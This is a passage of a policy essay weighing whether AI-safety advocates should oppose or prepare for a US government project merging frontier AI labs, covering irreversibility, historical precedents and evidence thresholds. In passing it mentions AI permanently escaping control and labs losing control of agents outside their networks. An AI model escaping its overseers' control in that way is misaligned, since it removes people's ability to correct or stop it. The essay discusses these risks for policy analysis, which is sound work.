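If a state project went ahead, its leaders might not choose advisers who had tried to stop it. This fear is reasonable, because in April the White House removed the new director of its AI testing centre after learning that he had worked for Anthropic. Some participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop expected safety-focused companies to join a government project willingly, partly to have more say over its speed and precautions.

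Advocates can prepare for a project without supporting it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though its author is unsure that such a project is a good idea and has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. But political feeling could change suddenly after a dramatic event, and leaders in a hurry might use whatever detailed plan was available. Opponents of an American project could publish a plan for the same reason and explain in it why they hope it won't be needed.

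Advocacy groups can also divide the work. One could campaign against consolidation while another drafts safety rules for a state project and takes no position on whether to start it. The second would probably keep its access to officials, and the first could make public criticisms that the second couldn't. This would be harder in a small field where the same few donors fund both groups, because officials might treat them as one.

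The access opponents lose may have little value, since advisers to a classified project might be unable to warn the public. Influence probably matters most while Congress is writing the project's rules, because legislators can still refuse to fund the project.

### The case for opposing early

Consolidation may be very hard to undo, which is the best reason to oppose it before anyone formally proposes it. The government can turn a private race into a state project next year if it needs to. Going back would be harder, because the labs would have merged their staff and models, and much of their research would have become secret. A new agency and its contractors would also lobby to keep the work. If someone had used the project to seize power, going back might be impossible. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes a similar argument for setting rules on openness now, before security exemptions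 become entrenched.

Keeping a choice open can be valuable even if the state project is no worse on average. Suppose officials could find out within a year whether they would run it well. Its risk is 17 percent if they would and 30 percent if they wouldn't. The two are equally likely, so the average is 23.5 percent, as before, and that is the risk if officials merge the labs today. If they wait, they can merge the labs only if they learn they would run the project well, and otherwise stay with the private race at 22.4 percent. The average risk is then 19.7 percent, 3.8 points lower than if they merge today. Waiting is therefore safer if the extra year of racing adds less risk than that and officials would act on what they learned.

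American history offers some hope that a takeover could be temporary. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, and the government returned them in March 1920. The railway companies had continued to exist, and Congress had set a legal time limit on government control. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the country's steel mills less than two months after he seized them, because Congress had not authorized the seizure. The history of nuclear technology is less encouraging. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel in 1946 and did not let private companies own any until 1964. A secret AI project with military uses would have more in common with nuclear technology than with the railways.

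But the private race can also become harder to stop. The Common Dreams article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of this. A company with such large bills will find it harder to stop selling new models, especially once it has public shareholders. A disaster in which AI permanently escaped control would also be as final as a dictatorship. Irreversibility is therefore a reason both to pass binding rules early and to oppose early consolidation.

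Advocates could also try to make consolidation easier to reverse instead of trying to rule it out. Congress could require its own approval before any agency directs more than one lab, keep the companies in existence, and set an end date for the project. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar time limit, requiring members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It would also let each founding country's leaders shut down the project's data centres.

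Such measures would be easiest to win now, while no official project exists and nobody's job depends on one. But they would also be easy to ignore, because members of Congress have many more urgent things to do than limit a project that nobody in power has proposed.

### What should change an opponent's mind

People who fear an AI catastrophe have often opposed nationalization only conditionally. In *Should we nationalize AI development?*, an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought most of them would not want it yet, but that this could change.

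Some evidence should make an opponent view a state project more favorably. Evidence that shows only that the project is becoming more likely is a reason to do different work, but not to change sides.

| What an opponent might learn | What should change |
|---|---|
| Congress plans a project with an independent safety board, limits on the president's control and an end date | The project looks safer, so supporting it may be reasonable |
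| Serious accidents continue and Congress still passes no binding rules | The private race looks worse |
| Security experts show that they could protect one project from China but not several | The case for a single project is stronger |
| China lacks the chips to respond to an American merger | A merger would be less likely to speed up the race |
| Loss of control looks much more likely than before | A project that reduces this risk is worth more, even if it concentrates power |
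| A state project is almost certain | Opponents should work on its rules, even if they still dislike it |

Some of this evidence will be available soon. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. If the companies miss these dates, opponents of consolidation will find it harder to argue that private labs can police themselves. Even if the companies meet them, having auditors will matter less than whether those auditors are free to publish bad news.

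Opponents can also watch for signs that a state project is coming. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalization, but expects officials to tighten their control in stages. They would begin with reports and tests, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring the labs into classified military work. The article lists four things that could speed this up:

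- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
- a major advance that the government learns about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as critical for hacking arguably already amount to the first trigger. Officials responded with a voluntary accord, so one trigger evidently wasn't enough to bring about a state project. If several came together, the chance of one could rise within weeks, and opponents would have little time to decide which safeguards to demand.

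Opponents of consolidation could test their position by writing down now what would change it. They might say they would accept a state project if Congress had passed no binding rules by the end of 2027, two more labs had lost control of agents outside their own networks, and the law creating the project gave an independent board the power to stop it. Others may prefer a different date or a higher number of accidents. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to keep changing them once a campaign has donors and a reputation to protect.
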